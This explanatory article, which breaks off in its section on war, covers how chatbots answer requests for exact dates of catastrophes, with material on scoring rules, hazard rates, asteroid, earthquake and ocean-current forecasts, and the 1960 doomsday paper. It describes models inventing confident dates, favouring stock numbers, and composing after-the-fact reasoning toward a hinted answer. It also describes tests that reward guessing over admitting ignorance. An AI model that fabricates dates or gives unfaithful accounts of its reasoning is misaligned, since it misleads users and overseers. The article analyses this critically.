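# How language models should handle requests for exact dates of future catastrophes

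## What people ask, and the terms needed to answer

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce similar text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are language models that hold conversations. People ask them for the day a war will start, the year of the next great earthquake, or the date the world will end. Nobody can support an exact date for most of these events, but a chatbot can still give one in a few seconds.

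It is hard to answer a request for the exact date of a catastrophe in a way that is truthful, useful and not needlessly frightening. An invented date is false. A bare "nobody knows" may be true, but it doesn't help someone in Los Angeles decide whether to pay for a stronger house, and it leaves out what scientists often know about how likely the event is over the coming years. Those likelihoods can frighten people, but soothing words may be untrue.

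### Five kinds of request

People asked experts for the dates of future catastrophes long before they asked chatbots. Franklin Wolfe, then a doctoral candidate in earthquake science at Harvard, wrote in 2019 that people asked him most often when the next big earthquake would happen. Requests to chatbots fall into five kinds, which differ mainly in whether a date exists yet and, if it does, who could know it.

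Some users ask whether to believe a date that a prophet or a viral post has already named. One rumor claimed that Earth would lose gravity for seven seconds on 12 August 2026, at 14:33 UTC. Gizmodo's *No, Earth Won't Lose Gravity for 7 Seconds on August 12* traces it to an Instagram video from December 2025, which blamed two crossing gravitational waves from black holes and claimed that NASA had put the probability at 94.7%. NASA had made no such prediction, and a spokesperson said Earth could lose its gravity only by losing its mass. According to IBTimes UK's *Will Earth Lose Gravity for Seven Seconds?*, the exact figures made the claim credible to some viewers. One person on the social network X asked Grok what would happen during the seven seconds, and Grok began its reply by labeling the story a viral hoax. Chatbots should treat prophecies the same way. In Life.ru's *Конец света отменяется?*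 (2026), ChatGPT gave a pastor's prophecy for 12–13 October 2026 a chance below 0.1%. In all these cases, the user supplies the date and the chatbot only has to judge whether the event is believable.

A total solar eclipse did occur on the same 12 August, over Greenland, Iceland and Spain, and astronomers had predicted the date long before. Anyone with the equations can calculate such dates from the motions of the Sun and Moon, and NASA has published maps of solar eclipses for 5,000 years, up to the year 3000. Astronomers can also predict the approaches of asteroids they have tracked for long enough. In 2004, Apophis looked as if it might hit Earth within decades. Later observations ruled out an impact for at least 100 years, and NASA's *Apophis* gives 13 April 2029 as the date it will pass safely. When someone asks about an event of this kind, a model should give the exact date rather than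 refuse.

An unfolding crisis is different, because the date may be fixed but secret. When The Jerusalem Post asked four chatbots in February 2026 for the date of a possible US strike on Iran, planners had reportedly chosen it weeks earlier. People who know such a date take care to keep it out of any text a language model could read. In other crises, nobody has chosen a date, or leaders will change it, and an outsider usually cannot tell which is the case.

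The US Geological Survey (USGS), the government's earthquake science agency, says in *Can you predict earthquakes?* that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. Under its definition, a prediction must give the date and time, the location and the magnitude. Its scientists can, however, calculate the probability of a significant earthquake in a given area within a certain number of years. The physics of a fault may already determine the day of its next rupture, but no measurement available today reveals that day.

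The last category is events without precedent, such as human extinction, which have neither a known date nor a record from which to estimate a rate. In Opper's *When will the world end?*, the AI company put that question to several models, and one reply included the objection that the wording presupposes a predictable date. Even the chance of such an event is a matter of opinion. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, ranging from 10%, the low end of the range given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is making a wild guess. The estimates also concern different events, since some people mean the death of everyone and others mean the collapse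 of civilization or a loss of human control.

### How a language model comes to produce a date

During the first stage of training, the model receives passages of text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The training software then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the word that did come next. To generate text, the model picks a likely word, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The war will start on", the likely continuations are dates, so the model writes a date. Nothing in this procedure checks for evidence. A model with no information can write "14 March" as fluently as a model with an eclipse table in its input can write "12 August".

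In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so it can know one only if the date appeared in its training text. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear just once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Unlike a birthday, the date of the next great earthquake is not recorded anywhere, and the only dates a model can have read for it are guesses, prophecies and hoaxes.

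Chatbots can decline to answer, and part of the purpose of the training that follows the first stage is to make them hold back. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a mechanism in the older model Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default leads it to reply that it has too little information. A second signal, which responds to familiar names, switches this mechanism off, so the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but not one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the model recognizes a name but has learned nothing else about it, the signal can still switch the mechanism off, and the model then makes up a plausible reply. Anthropic tested this with people's names, but a similar error seems likely enough with a famous fault line or a much-discussed war, which are also familiar.

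If the evidence favors no particular day, a model may still name one because it tends to produce certain numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and computed the exact probability of each possible answer. For the range 1 to 30, with the start of the reply supplied, the conversational version of Google's small model Gemma 3 4B put practically all its probability on 17. Before conversational training, the model had spread its probability fairly evenly. Ansari compared 15 such pairs, and in every one the training made the probabilities less even. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a model that answered 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. When 42 was forbidden, it answered 37 in about half of the calls. Neither study asked for dates, but a day of the month is also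 a number from a short list, so a confident "the 17th" may reflect the same tendency and no evidence about the date.

The reasons a model gives for a date are also weak evidence. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, which it could not easily calculate, Claude described working it out, but the researchers found no trace of that calculation inside the model. When they gave it a hint about the result, Claude sometimes worked backward and composed steps that led to the hinted result. A model could have produced its reasons for a date, such as troop movements, in the same way.

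Many chatbots can also search the news before they reply, which helps with anything reporters have published. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026 on 150 multiple-choice questions a day, all drawn from that day's BBC reports. The best systems got about 95% right. Accuracy fell sharply when a question's premise was slightly wrong, so a user who asks about a false date may get a wrong answer. Search also cannot find a date that planners have kept secret or that has not yet been determined.

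Finally, whether a model names an outcome can depend as much on the wording of the request as on what anyone knows. *FutureWorld* (2026), a test of how well AI systems forecast, includes instructions in its prompts not to refuse and not to write "I cannot predict the future." These instructions are reasonable in a test, where every question will get an answer and a bad guess harms nobody.

### Forecasts and how to score them

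"The earthquake will strike on 14 March" is a point prediction, which names one value without stating how likely it is. A probabilistic forecast gives the chance of an event by a stated time, or spreads probability over possible dates. Questions about timing are easy to put in this form. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running test of human and machine forecasters, sets eight deadlines for some of its questions, from seven days to ten years ahead. Eight such answers about an earthquake would show how the chance builds up over time without predicting a single day.

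A forecast is worth scoring only if it is specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. USGS gives the example of a self-styled predictor who announces that a magnitude 4 earthquake will happen somewhere in the United States within 30 days, a prediction that some earthquake will always fit.

Estimates of probability usually start from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. People have predicted the end of the world many times. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *When will the world end?* lists dates from a bishop of Tours (between 799 and 806), Pope Innocent III (1284), Martin Luther (no later than 1600) and the cult leader Jim Jones (1967), all of which passed without the world ending. These failures are a good reason to doubt the next prophet, but a poorer guide to the risk of extinction itself. Nobody would survive to record an extinction, so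 any record that people can consult will show a rate of zero. The case against the gravity rumor rests on physics as well as on the failure of earlier rumors.

Calibration is agreement between stated chances and outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance should happen. If someone gives a 20% chance to each of ten events and two happen, the result fits perfect calibration, but ten cases are weak evidence. Exactly two events would still happen in 19% of such sets of ten if the true chance of each were 10%, and in 12% of them if it were 40%.

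The Brier score measures accuracy as the squared gap, averaged over all questions, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, each of the eight events that did not happen adds (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, and each of the two that did adds (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The total is 0.32 + 1.28 = 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.16. A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 50% gets 0.25.

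The table shows what the score for the same ten events would have been if the forecaster had stated some other chance for all of them. The last column leaves out the squaring.

| Chance stated for each event | Brier score | Average gap without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

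The Brier score is lowest on average when the forecaster states 20%, the true frequency. In general, if events happen with frequency *q* and the forecaster always states *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* = *q*. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. The plain gap between forecast and outcome isn't a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believed in a 20% chance would get the best expected score by stating 0%.

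Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. A second person might give 50% to four of the ten events, including the two that happen, and 0% to the other six. This person is just as well calibrated as the first, but has separated the likely events from the unlikely ones, and scores 0.10. A low score also does not prove skill when the events are rare. If 1% of the events in a field happen, someone who gives 1% to every event will average about 0.01 without knowing anything about the individual cases.

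Many of the tests that developers use for language models are not proper in this sense. Kalai and colleagues point out that most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and a model that always names a day will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it has no idea.

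## Why a probability does not yield an exact date

Scientists can often estimate how likely a flood or an earthquake is in any one year. A formula can turn that estimate into a probability for every possible date, but not into a single date. To pick one, a forecaster must also decide which errors matter most, and facts about the hazard cannot settle that.

### From a yearly chance to a spread of dates

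The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival function, *S*(*t*), is the chance that the event has not happened by time *t*. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, then *S*(*t*) = exp(−*ht*).

If an imaginary catastrophe has a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, the chance that it has happened by a given time, 1 − *S*(*t*), is about 1% after one year, 9.5% after ten, 26% after 30 and 63% after 100. The most likely single day is the first, with a chance of about 0.003%, or one in 36,500. Each later day is slightly less likely, because the catastrophe can happen then only if it has not already happened. The median date, by which the chance reaches 50%, is 69 years away. The mean is 100 years away, because a few very long waits raise the average. A 90% prediction interval, which should contain the true date nine times in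 ten, runs from about 5 to 300 years if it leaves out the earliest 5% and the latest 5% of the probability.

With a constant rate, the median and mean waiting times stay the same for as long as the catastrophe has not happened. If it has not struck by 2076, the median will still be 69 years ahead and the mean 100 years ahead. A forecaster who gave the mean date, 2126, in 2026 would have to give 2176 in 2076, and the event would never be overdue. Many real hazards have rates that rise or fall, which changes the numbers, but the probability is still spread over many dates.

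### The best single date depends on the cost of a miss

The table shows how three single-date answers would do, on average, for this catastrophe.

| Date named | Chance of naming the right day | Average miss | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow (the mode) | 0.0027% | 100 years | 20,000 |
| 69 years away (the median) | 0.0014% | 69 years | 10,900 |
| 100 years away (the mean) | 0.0010% | 74 years | 10,000 |

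If only an exact hit counts, the best answer is the mode, the most likely single date. Here that is tomorrow, which is an absurd answer for anyone making plans. If the penalty grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is the median. Naming a date one year later adds a year to the error if the event comes early and removes a year if it comes late, and these effects balance where early and late are equally likely. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, very large misses dominate and the best answer is the mean. *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021) sets out the same three pairs of penalty and answer.

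In practice, naming a date that is too late usually does more harm than naming one that is too early, because the catastrophe arrives before people are ready. Suppose that each year of error does 19 times as much harm when the date is too late as when it is too early. The best date to name is then the one with a 5% chance of being too late, which is only five years away. The hazard is the same in every case, but the best date has ranged from tomorrow to a century from now. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that a forecaster who must give a single value needs to know in advance either the penalty for errors or which quantity to report, such as the mean. People who ask a chatbot when a catastrophe will happen usually don't specify either one.

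### A high risk over a short period

An exact date is not much more useful when the danger is near. Suppose analysts estimate a 60% chance that one country will attack another within 30 days, with every day equally likely. Each day then has a 2% chance, so any day a chatbot names has a 98% chance of being wrong. The chance of an attack within the first week is 14%. Someone deciding whether to leave the threatened country can use the weekly and monthly probabilities much more easily than a date that is almost certainly wrong.

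Naming a day can also mislead people after that day has passed. If a chatbot names the tenth day and no attack comes by then, its user may relax, although the chance of an attack in the remaining 20 days is still 50%. The hazard rate, which is the chance of an attack on a given day if none has come before, rises from 2% on the first day to 4.8% on the thirtieth, because the same 2% becomes a larger share of the possibilities that remain.

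Some predicted dates will be right by luck. If 30 chatbots each named a different day, there would be a 60% chance that one of them was correct, and people would probably remember that one. One correct date is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can predict dates.

### Events that may never happen

A war between two particular countries may never happen. If the chance that it ever happens is 30%, the survival function levels off at 70%. The chance that the war has begun never reaches 50%, so there is no median date. There is no mean date either, because the war has no date in 70% of possible futures.

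A user could still ask when the war would start if it did. If, in the futures where war happens, it arrives at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, half of those wars begin within seven years. The overall chance of war within seven years is only 15%, however, because most futures contain no war. A chatbot that shortens "probably within seven years, if it happens at all" to "probably within seven years" therefore makes a false claim, because it presents a 15% chance as more likely than not.

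Years without war change the estimate here, unlike in the example with a known constant rate. After ten such years, the chance that the war will ever happen has fallen from 30% to about 14%, because a war that was going to happen would often have started by then.

### When nobody is sure of the rate

The examples so far have used a known rate. Suppose instead that, given the evidence, the rate is equally likely to be 0.002 or 0.018 a year. The average is still 0.01, but the forecasts differ.

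| Forecast | Rate known to be 0.01 | Rate either 0.002 or 0.018 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| Chance within 100 years | 63% | 51% |
| Median | 69 years | 97 years |
| Mean | 100 years | 278 years |
| 90% prediction interval | 5 to 300 years | 5 to 1,150 years |

Doubt about the rate barely changes the chance of the event in the next ten years, but it nearly triples the mean wait and almost quadruples the upper end of the interval. Over a short period, the chance depends almost entirely on the average rate. The long waits come mainly from the possibility that the rate is low, and a century without the event would raise the probability of the low rate from 50% to 83%. Two experts who disagree about the distant future can therefore agree closely about the coming decade, so a chatbot's answer depends much less on which expert is right if it gives the chance for that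 decade rather than an expected date.

### Scoring a spread of dates

The Brier score judges a forecast for one deadline. To judge a forecast that covers every date, statisticians use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let *F*(*s*) be the stated chance that the event has happened by time *s*. If the event happens at time *t*, the score is

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*s*) − 1{*s* ≥ *t*})² d*s*

where 1{*s* ≥ *t*} equals 0 before the event and 1 from then on. The squared gap inside the integral is the Brier score for deadline *s*, and the integral adds these scores up over all deadlines. The result is in units of time, and lower is better. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, note that the CRPS, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, at least for forecasts with a finite mean.

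The same formula works for a single date. If a forecaster names only the date *x*, then *F* jumps from 0 to 1 at *x*. The squared gap is 1 between *x* and *t* and 0 everywhere else, so the score is |*x* − *t*|, the size of the miss. A tester can therefore compare a model that names a day with one that gives a spread of probabilities. For the catastrophe with a known rate of 0.01, the average score is 100 years for naming tomorrow, 69 for naming the median, and 50 for stating the whole distribution.

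Rewarding forecasters according to the probability they placed on the true date can rank a biased forecaster above an unbiased one with the same information. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology showed this by simulating the time until failure of 10,000 products and giving several imaginary forecasters different knowledge or different biases. The CRPS correctly ranked the best-informed, unbiased forecaster first, with an average of 0.495 months (lower is better), ahead of a pessimist who had the same information but expected failures too soon (0.576). Rewarding the probability density at the true time put the pessimist first. Under that rule, forecasters gain by assigning more probability to the most likely dates than they believe is correct.

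Most catastrophes that people ask about have not happened yet, and testers cannot wait 300 years to grade an answer. Leaving these cases out would make forecasters who name early dates look better than they are, so Taggart and colleagues stop the integral at the time of grading, *τ*. If the event has not happened by then, the score is the integral of *F*(*s*)² from 0 to *τ*. After ten years without the event, someone who had named a date three years ahead would score 7 years, while someone who had stated the constant rate of 0.01 would score 0.03 years, or about 11 days. Someone who had named a date 50 years ahead would still have a perfect score of zero, so a tester needs many events before the scores are informative.

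Taggart and colleagues prove that no scoring method of this kind can reward an honest mean date when the cut-off is fixed, because the mean depends on waits that extend past the cut-off. These methods can still score medians, other quantiles (dates by which the chance reaches a stated level) and prediction intervals built from quantiles. Testers should therefore ask a model for a quantile, such as the date by which it gives a 10% chance, rather than the "expected date".

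*Countdown Regression*, a 2018 paper on predicting the time until medical events, proposed a version of the CRPS that stopped at the cut-off for events that had not happened but continued past it for those that had. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work showed this score is not always proper. Past the cut-off, it counts only events that have already happened, so forecasters can improve their score by claiming that every remaining event will happen immediately after the cut-off. Jonkers and colleagues remove this incentive by applying the same cut-off to the forecast and the outcome. Where the cut-off varies from case to case and the tester only partly observes it, they average the score over the cut-offs consistent with the data.

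### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

On 4 November 1960, *Science* published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot. They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. According to the subtitle, human population would approach infinity on this date "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

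Under ordinary exponential growth, a population takes the same time to double at every size, and it never becomes infinite. The three authors, from the University of Illinois, assumed that people can cooperate, so that a larger population would be better at overcoming natural limits and would grow by a larger percentage each year. Each doubling then takes roughly half of the time that remains, and infinitely many doublings fit in before a fixed date. The formula is

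*N* = *K* / (*t*₀ − *t*)^*k*

where *N* is the population, *t* is the year and *t*₀ is doomsday. The best fit had *K* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ and *k* = 0.99, and the estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. For doomsday, it gave *t*₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years.

The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to mid-November, but the error of ±5.50 years runs from May 2021 to May 2032. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* claims to predict doomsday only to within about 10 years, and it does not specify the probability that the date falls within the error range. If ±5.50 is one standard error of a bell curve, 13 November 2026 had a chance of about one in 5,000, even assuming that the formula was right and the population could become infinite. The exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, according to the population scientist Joel Cohen in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13,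 2026* (Gibbs, 2026).

The error of 5.5 years also allows only for scatter around the curve, not for the curve having the wrong shape. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, a later study that used a more complicated curve, put the critical date at 2052 ± 10 years, which does not overlap with the 1960 range. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) fitted newer data and got 2030. Yakovenko also recounts that earlier researchers had tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the data up to 2000, and that all three dates fit with only small changes in the exponent (0.88, 1.01 and 1.14).

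The formula gave good estimates of the total population for about three decades. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* entitled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the change much earlier, to within a few years of the 1960 article. Both accounts can be right, because slower growth takes time to show up in the total. A forecast can therefore stay accurate for years after its main assumption has failed.

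By the middle of 2023, the formula implied 54 billion people, compared with 8.06 billion in the World Bank data Yakovenko used. For 1 July 2026, it implied about 480 billion. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which draws on United Nations projections, gives 8.30 billion for that day and growth of 0.83% for the year. According to Cohen, von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. DeGeurin (2026) notes in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* that people in many countries now worry about falling birth rates.

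Forecasters still disagree widely about when the world's population will peak. In 2024, the United Nations expected it to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (UN Geneva, 2024). Yakovenko replaced the curve that rises to infinity with one that peaks in 2030. Both projections use modern data, but their peaks are more than 50 years apart.

Von Foerster and his co-authors on the 1960 article had called for smaller families of just over two children, which would have stopped the growth that their formula assumed. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the article with von Foerster, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth. Reporters took the date more literally. TIME magazine presented von Foerster as "the latest to cry extinction of the human race", and in October 2026 the headline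 of DeGeurin's article in *Popular Science* still gave the exact day, without the "if" or the error of 5.5 years.

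## What can be dated: asteroids, earthquakes, ocean currents, war and AI

Some catastrophes can be dated more precisely than others. Astronomers can name the day of a possible asteroid impact years ahead. Seismologists know where large earthquakes are likely and roughly how strong they could be, but not when they will happen. Climate scientists disagree about whether a major system of Atlantic currents will collapse this century or much later. Wars and AI catastrophes are harder still to date, partly because people disagree about what would count as one.

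### Asteroids

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and astronomers soon calculated that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. They could name the day because the asteroid's orbit would bring it close to Earth then, but they could not yet calculate its position on that day precisely enough to know whether it would hit.

In late January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth passed 1%, the level at which the International Asteroid Warning Network issues a public notice. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records how the estimates changed over the following month.

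| Date of estimate | Chance of hitting Earth | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| Early February 2025 | 2.3% | Not stated |
| 18 February | 3.1% | Not stated |
| 19 February | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1% |
| Late February | 0.004% | 1.7% |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest chance of impact NASA had ever recorded for an object of this size or larger. The European Space Agency's (ESA) own estimate peaked at 2.8% on the same day, just above the 2.7% that astronomers briefly gave the much larger asteroid Apophis in 2004, according to ESA (2025).

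Each night of observations during these weeks narrowed the range of places where the asteroid could be on the critical day, although its orbit had not changed. As long as Earth lay within that range, Earth took up a growing share of it. In a simplified example, an asteroid is equally likely to cross at any point on a line 100 Earth diameters long, and Earth is somewhere on that line. The chance of a hit is 1%. If better data shorten the line to 32 diameters and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. If the next observations shorten the line so that it no longer reaches Earth, the chance falls to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and sudden fall as the usual pattern.

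The estimate of 3.1% was therefore not a mistake. If astronomers are well calibrated, about 97 of every 100 asteroids given a 3.1% chance of impact will miss. Throughout the climb from 1% to 3.1%, the estimate was more likely to fall next than to keep rising.

In June 2025, NASA (2025) raised the chance that the asteroid would hit the Moon from 3.8% to 4.3%, after the James Webb Space Telescope had improved the estimate of its future position by nearly 20%. The asteroid was by then too faint for any other telescope. Webb observed it twice more in February 2026, and in March NASA (2026) ruled out an impact. The asteroid should pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface.

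An answer about a possible asteroid impact should give the date of the estimate as well as the date of the impact, because the estimate depends on the latest observations. A chatbot relying on text written on 18 February 2025 would give a 3.1% chance of an impact that astronomers nearly ruled out within a week.

An asteroid's size also matters, because many people who ask about an impact are thinking of the end of the world. IAWN's *2024 YR4* gives an early size estimate of 40 to 90 meters and a later one, from Webb's measurements, of 60 ± 7 meters. ESA expected that an asteroid in the earlier range could severely damage a local region, so even a certain impact would not have threatened humanity.

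Astronomers cannot date an impact by an asteroid that nobody has discovered. Without an orbit, they can give only the average rate at which objects of a given size hit Earth. NASA plans to launch a space telescope, Near-Earth Object Surveyor, in September 2027 at the earliest to find more of these asteroids. For each one found, astronomers can replace part of the general risk with a list of dated approaches, nearly all of them harmless.

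### Earthquakes

No comparable observation exists for a fault. USGS holds that nobody has ever predicted a major earthquake, and it does not expect anyone to learn how in the foreseeable future. USGS's *PubTalk 1/2018* (2018) explains that commonly cited warning signs, such as swarms of small earthquakes, radon in well water or strange behavior in animals, frequently appear with no large earthquake afterward, and that most earthquakes have no warning signs at all. It also describes an apparent success in China several decades ago, when small earthquakes and restless animals led to a forecast, and many people slept outdoors and survived the earthquake. The next large earthquake in China came without such warning signs, and thousands of people died.

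Seismologists can estimate the chance of an earthquake over several decades. For the San Francisco Bay Area, USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake will occur* gives a 72% chance of an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.7 within 30 years, 51% for magnitude 7 and 20% for magnitude 7.5. The figures for the Los Angeles area are 60%, 46% and 31%. San Francisco is therefore more likely to have a damaging earthquake, but Los Angeles is more likely to have a very large one. Someone who asks about "the big one" could mean either, so a probability is of little use without a magnitude.

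The Bay Area figure dates from 2014. In September 2026, USGS recalculated it at the request of the *San Francisco Chronicle* and got 74.1%, as Quarnstrom (2026) reports in *A Bay Area Earthquake Drought Has Increased the Probability of a Quake*. The chance rose because no such earthquake had struck since 2014 and stress had continued to build up on the faults. Over those twelve years, the total for the region rose by about two percentage points, and the chance for the San Andreas fault alone rose from 21.9% to 25.5%. These hazard rates increase slowly with time, unlike the constant rate in the imaginary catastrophe above.

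If the rate were constant over the 30 years, 74.1% would correspond to about 4.4% a year, or one chance in 8,000 on any given day. In *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (White, 2026), the seismologist Lucy Jones says the next one could come tomorrow or in a hundred years. Both are possible but unlikely for the region as a whole. At the same constant rate, the chance of a hundred years without a magnitude 6.7 earthquake would be only about 1%. An answer that says only that an earthquake could happen at any time is true but leaves out most of what seismologists know.

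Seismologists once tried to give a much narrower window. The San Andreas fault near Parkfield, in central California, had produced six moderate earthquakes since 1857, an average of 22 years apart, with the last in 1966. In 1985, William Bakun and Allan Lindh forecast another of about magnitude 6 around 1988, with a 95% chance that it would happen by the end of 1992. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, this was the first earthquake prediction that the official US review council had approved. Scientists filled the area with instruments.

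The earthquake struck on 28 September 2004, almost 12 years after the deadline, though the forecast was right about its location and size. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (2005) reports that it had a magnitude of 6.0 and occurred in the middle of the instruments that scientists had installed to record it.

The evidence for the 95% forecast was weak from the start. Six earthquakes give only five intervals, and the most recent, from 1934 to 1966, had lasted 32 years. Yet the forecast allowed only a 5% chance that the next interval would exceed about 26 and a half years. *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* concluded, while scientists were still waiting for the earthquake, that the studies behind the 95% figure appeared to have been too simple. The miss alone does not discredit the forecast, because one in 20 forecasts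 made with 95% confidence should fail.

The Nankai Trough, an undersea fault zone off Japan's Pacific coast, can produce earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9. The Japanese government's Earthquake Research Committee had put the chance of one within 30 years at about 80%. In 2025, the committee replaced this figure with two ranges, according to Science Japan's *Nankai Trough megaquake* (2025). One method gave about 60% to 90% or higher, and another, which the committee uses for earthquakes elsewhere in Japan, gave 20% to 50%. The Japan Times puts the top of the higher range at 94.5%.

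The method behind the old figure assumes that the more the ground rose in the last earthquake, the longer the fault needs to build up stress for the next. It relied heavily on historical documents from a single port, Murotsu, for the size of past rises. According to Asia Business Daily's *Should We Cancel Trips to Japan?*, critics found these documents ambiguous and suspected that construction work had altered the ground there. The 2025 revision reflects doubt about these measurements, and the fault may be no more or less dangerous than before.

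The two methods give very different estimates. At a constant rate, a 20% chance over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, and a 94.5% chance is about 9% a year. Both ranges still fall in the highest of the committee's three risk categories, so the advice to people on that coast is the same. A chatbot's answer would now be out of date if it gave only "80%", and averaging the two ranges would imply more precision than the committee chose to claim.

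### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. If it collapsed, northern Europe would become much colder and tropical rainfall would shift. Unlike an earthquake, a collapse would take decades or longer, so "the date" could mean the year it becomes unavoidable, the year it begins or the year the currents have nearly stopped.

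In 2021, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expressed medium confidence that the Atlantic overturning circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100. Two years later, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen of the University of Copenhagen estimated in *Nature Communications* that it would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continued on their current path, with a 95% interval from 2025 to 2095. News headlines emphasized the early end of that range.

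As a system approaches a tipping point, past which it shifts into a different state, it recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens looked for these changes in sea-surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic since 1870, which they used as a substitute for direct measurements of the currents. They then extrapolated the trend to estimate when the system would become unstable.

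Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues replied in *Science Advances* in 2024 that nobody can calculate a tipping date reliably in this way. They objected that the extrapolation assumes the circulation behaves like a simple mathematical model and the pressure on it grows steadily. They added that a temperature record from one region may not represent the whole circulation, and that the early part of the record comes from scattered ship measurements, with gaps that researchers have filled by estimation. When they varied these choices, the calculated date ranged from 2050 to 8065.

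The dispute is about which uncertainty the interval of 2025 to 2095 includes. Like the ±5.5 years in the 1960 doomsday article, it covers only the uncertainty that remains if the model and the data are suitable. The reply shows that the choice of model and data contributes far more uncertainty. The reply does not show that a collapse this century is unlikely, because the method can neither support nor rule out an early date.

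Later work gives more reasons to doubt the timing. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, built a simple model in which two regions of the ocean can shut down one after the other. The warning signals trend differently depending on what is measured in the model. An observer who sees such a signal would struggle to tell whether a partial or a full collapse will follow, or when.

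Even a correct date for the tipping point might be of little help in predicting when people would notice. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a review of the evidence on the AMOC, cites simulations in which the collapse followed the tipping point by up to 1,300 years. The review assigns low confidence to any estimate of the timing, but medium confidence to the more useful claim that the risk of crossing a tipping point rises faster and faster as emissions accumulate.

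*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (2026) discusses an indicator from climate models that puts the start of an AMOC collapse at about 2.5°C of global warming. An earlier estimate had put the threshold at 4°C. The world could reach 2.5°C around 2060, depending on how fast it warms from its present level of about 1.5°C. The paper argues that the speed of warming may matter as well as the amount, and people can change both by changing emissions. A chatbot that gives the 2060 date should therefore include the warming it assumes, so that readers don't think the collapse is inevitable.

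### War

The base rate of war is hard to use, even though it is easy to calculate. In a 2018 study of the severity of wars between states, Aaron Clauset counted 95 that began between 1823 and 2003, or about one every two years. At that rate, there is about a 41% chance that at least one new war starts somewhere in a given year. The chance of a war between two particular countries is tiny. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs, so if a war broke out between one pair every two years, the average pair would face a chance of about one in 37,000 a year.

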